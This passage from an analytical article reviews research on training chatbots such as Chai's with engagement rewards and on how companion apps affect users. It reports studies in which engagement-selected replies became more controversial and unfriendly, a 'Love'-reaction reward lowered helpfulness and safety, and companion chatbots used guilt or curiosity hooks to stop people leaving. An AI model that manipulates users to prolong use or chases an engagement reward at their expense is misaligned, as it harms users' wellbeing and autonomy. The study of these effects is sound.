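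The researchers trained it on a weighted sum of 26 predictions about the user, including whether they would return, gain an insight, show appreciation or complain. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return alone raised estimated retention by 0.78 points, compared with 1.54 for the full sum. Whether someone comes back next week depends only slightly on any one reply, so the prediction hardly differs between candidate replies. Chai's retry label may have done so well because a retry is an immediate reaction to a particular reply and seems to carry some information about whether the user will return. The simulated figures are only rough guides because another model estimated the retention.

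Developers can also check whether a signal correlates with retention before training on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers chose "Love" reactions partly because these had the strongest correlation with later retention.

Whether longer conversations go with more return visits may also depend on what people want from a chatbot. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the Agnes AI platform a chatbot with a warm, empathetic persona or a neutral one for 18 days. The warm persona lengthened first sessions by 16.0% for people who came to socialise and by 15.9% for people who came to learn. It increased the number of later sessions by 49.4% for socialising but did not significantly increase it for learning. Chai's users mostly resemble the socialisers. However, Li and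 colleagues changed the chatbot's whole manner rather than training it on engagement.

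## What engagement rewards do to replies and to users

Irvine and colleagues counted messages, retries and return visits. They did not ask users how they felt or whether they had come to depend on the app, and they did not publish a comparison of the replies the reward model selected with those it rejected. Later research has addressed some of these questions, mostly by studying other chatbots.

### Continued use as a sign of enjoyment

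The 2023 study rests on the idea that people keep chatting because they enjoy it. Irvine and colleagues argue that because a social chatbot exists to entertain, engagement is the critical property to optimise. There is some truth to this, since a bored user can easily close the app, and someone who still opens it on day 30 has had a month to find other things to do.

User feedback on individual replies supports the same conclusion. Most ratings were four stars, the maximum. Users accepted about four in five replies without a retry, and every reward model in the thirty-day test lowered the retry rate.

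Only people who are still chatting can rate a reply, and most of them ignored the request to do so. The researchers also do not break the ratings down by group, so the ratings cannot show that a reward model made anyone happier. Retries record only whether a reply suited the user at that moment, so they would miss a user who liked every reply but later regretted staying up to chat.

### What the rewards favour in a reply

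The nearest published test of how Chai's continuation label affects wording is *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024), from Meta and New York University. Pang, Roller and colleagues trained classifiers on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, to predict how users would react. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to each test message, and a classifier picked one, much as in Chai's system. One classifier predicted whether the user would answer at all, which is the continuation label with K=1.

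Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the ordinary chatbot's. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply was controversial, unfriendly and so on, and agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Net preference | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
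|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier (ordinary chatbot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Replies chosen to get any answer at all were more often controversial and unfriendly, and crowdworkers liked them no better than ordinary replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies provoke people into writing back.

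The figures are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per system. With so few replies, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is a little under two standard errors, and the rise in unfriendly ones is only about one. The gap between the "any answer" and "joyful answer" classifiers is much clearer, at more than four standard errors for controversial replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of signal matters than that the continuation signal does harm. The increase in questions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because picking BlenderBot's most probable candidate was enough to raise the share to 43%.

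Chai's replies probably shifted less than those of Pang and colleagues, because Chai chose each reply from four candidates rather than 20. Under a bound proved by Beirami and colleagues, choosing among four candidates can make a typical reply at most about 1.9 times as likely, compared with 7.7 times for 20. The two chatbots were also trained on very different text, and Pang and colleagues never tested their selected replies on live users.

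They cite the Chai study as work that used retry rates and "manually-annotated engagement metrics". This description omits the continuation label, the one closest to their own, and "manually-annotated" is a loose term for star ratings that users gave in the app.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, describes a reward that changed a chatbot in a different way. The reward was based on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI assistant put on about 0.1% of its replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then retrained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using a weighted mix of that prediction and separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

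The new model received 9.7% more hearts with a weight of 0.1 on them than with no weight, and 28% more with a weight of 0.3, or about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The researchers nonetheless write in their introduction that the model gained up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

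People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies from the model trained without the heart reward, 2.0% with a smaller weight on that reward and 2.8% with a larger one. In one example, the user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Both models trained with the heart reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

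Chai's continuation label has the opposite bias, because it penalises replies that help end a conversation. The heart reward also penalised refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal even when it is right. Meta used a separate safety score to offset this, but the Chai study had none.

### Safety and retention in Chai's own test

*Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) reports a test by Chai's researchers of whether users stay with a safer chatbot. The researchers gave separate groups of new users one of five chatbots and measured retention after 30 days. They started from the same literature-trained GPT-J as the engagement study and trained it further, first on safer literature and then on replies that users had rewritten. They scored each chatbot's safety as one minus the average probability of toxicity that an automatic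 classifier assigned to its replies.

| Chatbot | Safety score | Gain in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | – |
| Trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| The same, plus users' edits with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| The same, plus all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All users' edits, with a moderation filter in the app | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Removing unsafe edits from the training data was associated with a smaller gain in retention, while adding a filter to the finished chatbot was associated with a larger one. Safety and retention can therefore conflict or agree, depending on how a company pursues safety. Lu and colleagues make the more specific claim that the best safety score is between 62.2% and 70.2%.

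Five chatbots are too few to support that much precision. The paper gives no margins of error or group sizes. If the margins were similar to those in the engagement study, each of these two differences of about seven points would be only slightly larger than one standard error. The evidence for gains over the original chatbot is much stronger, but all of the improved chatbots had extra training, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from users' edits may have mattered more than safety.

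They also cite the engagement study to support the statement that a more engaging chatbot "translates to a higher level of user retention". The statement is fair as a comparison with the baseline, but it leaves out the mismatch between conversation length and retention in the thirty-day test.

### Staying without enjoying it

None of the following studies of users varied the reward. Several randomly varied the chatbot's behaviour. This can show how that behaviour affects people, but not how much of it an engagement reward would produce.

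An experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) bears most directly on the assumption that people stay because they are enjoying themselves. In it, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with one of six scripted messages. After a polite farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed 16 seconds. When the companion claimed to have one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds.

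Four other manipulative messages, such as a plea not to leave, also kept people chatting longer than the polite farewell did. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and the person said again that they wanted to leave in about three-quarters of them.

Under the continuation label with K=1, every message that got an answer would count as a good reply. A company that measured retention might see a different result. In another of the group's experiments, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

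De Freitas and colleagues also checked how common such messages are. GPT-4o played the user for four messages on each of six apps and then sent a goodbye, 200 times per app. The replies were manipulative in 59.0% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. (The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no real user wrote them.)

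Chai had publicly described an engagement reward, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes of the five. This counts against a simple link between the two, although its rivals may have rewarded engagement more heavily without publishing it, and Chai had had two years to change its models. Characters in novels and role-play also plead with people not to leave, so a chatbot can learn to do this from its training text without any engagement reward.

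### Attachment, loneliness and wellbeing

People can grow more attached to a chatbot over several weeks while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to claim feelings and experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm. Each person chatted with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

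After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Sadness at the end of the conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. These effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off.

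The researchers then compared changes in how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they were to part from it. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%, roughly as expected if attachment follows enjoyment. But 23% became sadder to part while liking the chatbot less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The study's schedule fixed how often people chatted, so the result does not show that they would have used an app more.

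Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect over the month was tiny. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had chatted only once, the personal conversations looked neutral and the political ones beneficial, but they had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-chat study.

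Five to ten minutes a day is also much less than the 90-minute sessions that Beauchamp described at Chai. Another four-week trial had a similar limitation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly varied the topics and whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.

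People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. This is the trial's most worrying result for a company that rewards long conversations, but it is a correlation. Participants chose how much to chat beyond the minimum, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether chatbot use as a whole helped or hurt.

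The engaging voice is closer to a test of a more engaging product. People used it for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, and at equal usage they were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the voice increased usage, and heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues held usage time constant in that comparison, so it leaves out any harm an engaging chatbot might do by increasing use.

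Surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who use chatbots for companionship report lower wellbeing, especially if they use them intensively or confide in them a lot, although heavier chatbot use in general is associated with higher wellbeing. It cannot establish whether using chatbots for companionship lowers wellbeing or whether unhappy people are more likely to use them that way.

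Short experiments have produced more favorable results for companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes evidence that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness, more than watching YouTube does and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment it covers, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly first.

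### The death of a Chai user

Weeks after the engagement paper appeared, the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after talking with a character on Chai for six weeks. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, his widow believes he would still be alive if he had not used the chatbot, and his psychiatrist agrees. His widow also said that she had worried about his mental state before the conversations began.

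In Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, which had developed GPT-J, because Chai itself had optimised the model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". He and Beauchamp also said they had tuned the model with human feedback.

Rialan's statement shows who shaped the chatbot's manner, but it does not identify a reward model. Chai Research presented the engagement study on its blog as an account of how its system worked, so a similar reward model may well have been running on the app at the time. Nothing published shows whether a reward model from the study was used in these conversations or, if it was, how it affected them.

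Chai responded by showing a message about crisis support when a conversation turned to suicide. Journalists at Vice tested the app after the change and could still get dangerous replies.

### Chai's position and the law in 2026

In a July 2026 press release, PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI*, Chai still described its app as "designed to be the most engaging social AI" and put its revenue at over $100 million a year. It also listed protecting customers' "long-term wellbeing" among the aims of its safety system. Apple was then reviewing the app, and Beauchamp called the new version the safest so far.

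Chai, which now writes its name CHAI, issued a statement in February describing a moderation filter and a classifier that scans conversations for signs of self-harm (CHAI, 2026). The company wants its chatbot to direct people in distress to helplines, professionals, friends or family. These measures don't address the effects of ordinary heavy use. Neither statement includes a measurement of users' wellbeing or explains what the current reward models learn from. On its research page, *Applied Research*, the company names engagement and monetization as the metrics that rise when its AI improves.

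Regulators have focused on children and crises. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined four companion services, including Chai, and found that none had robust age checks.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has a narrower definition. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) lists its three conditions: the system remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

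The California law requires companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. For minors, companies must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, block sexually explicit material and regularly remind them to take a break. None of the duties in the committee's summary limits what a company may reward in training. The break reminders come closest to restricting engagement, but they are required only for minors.
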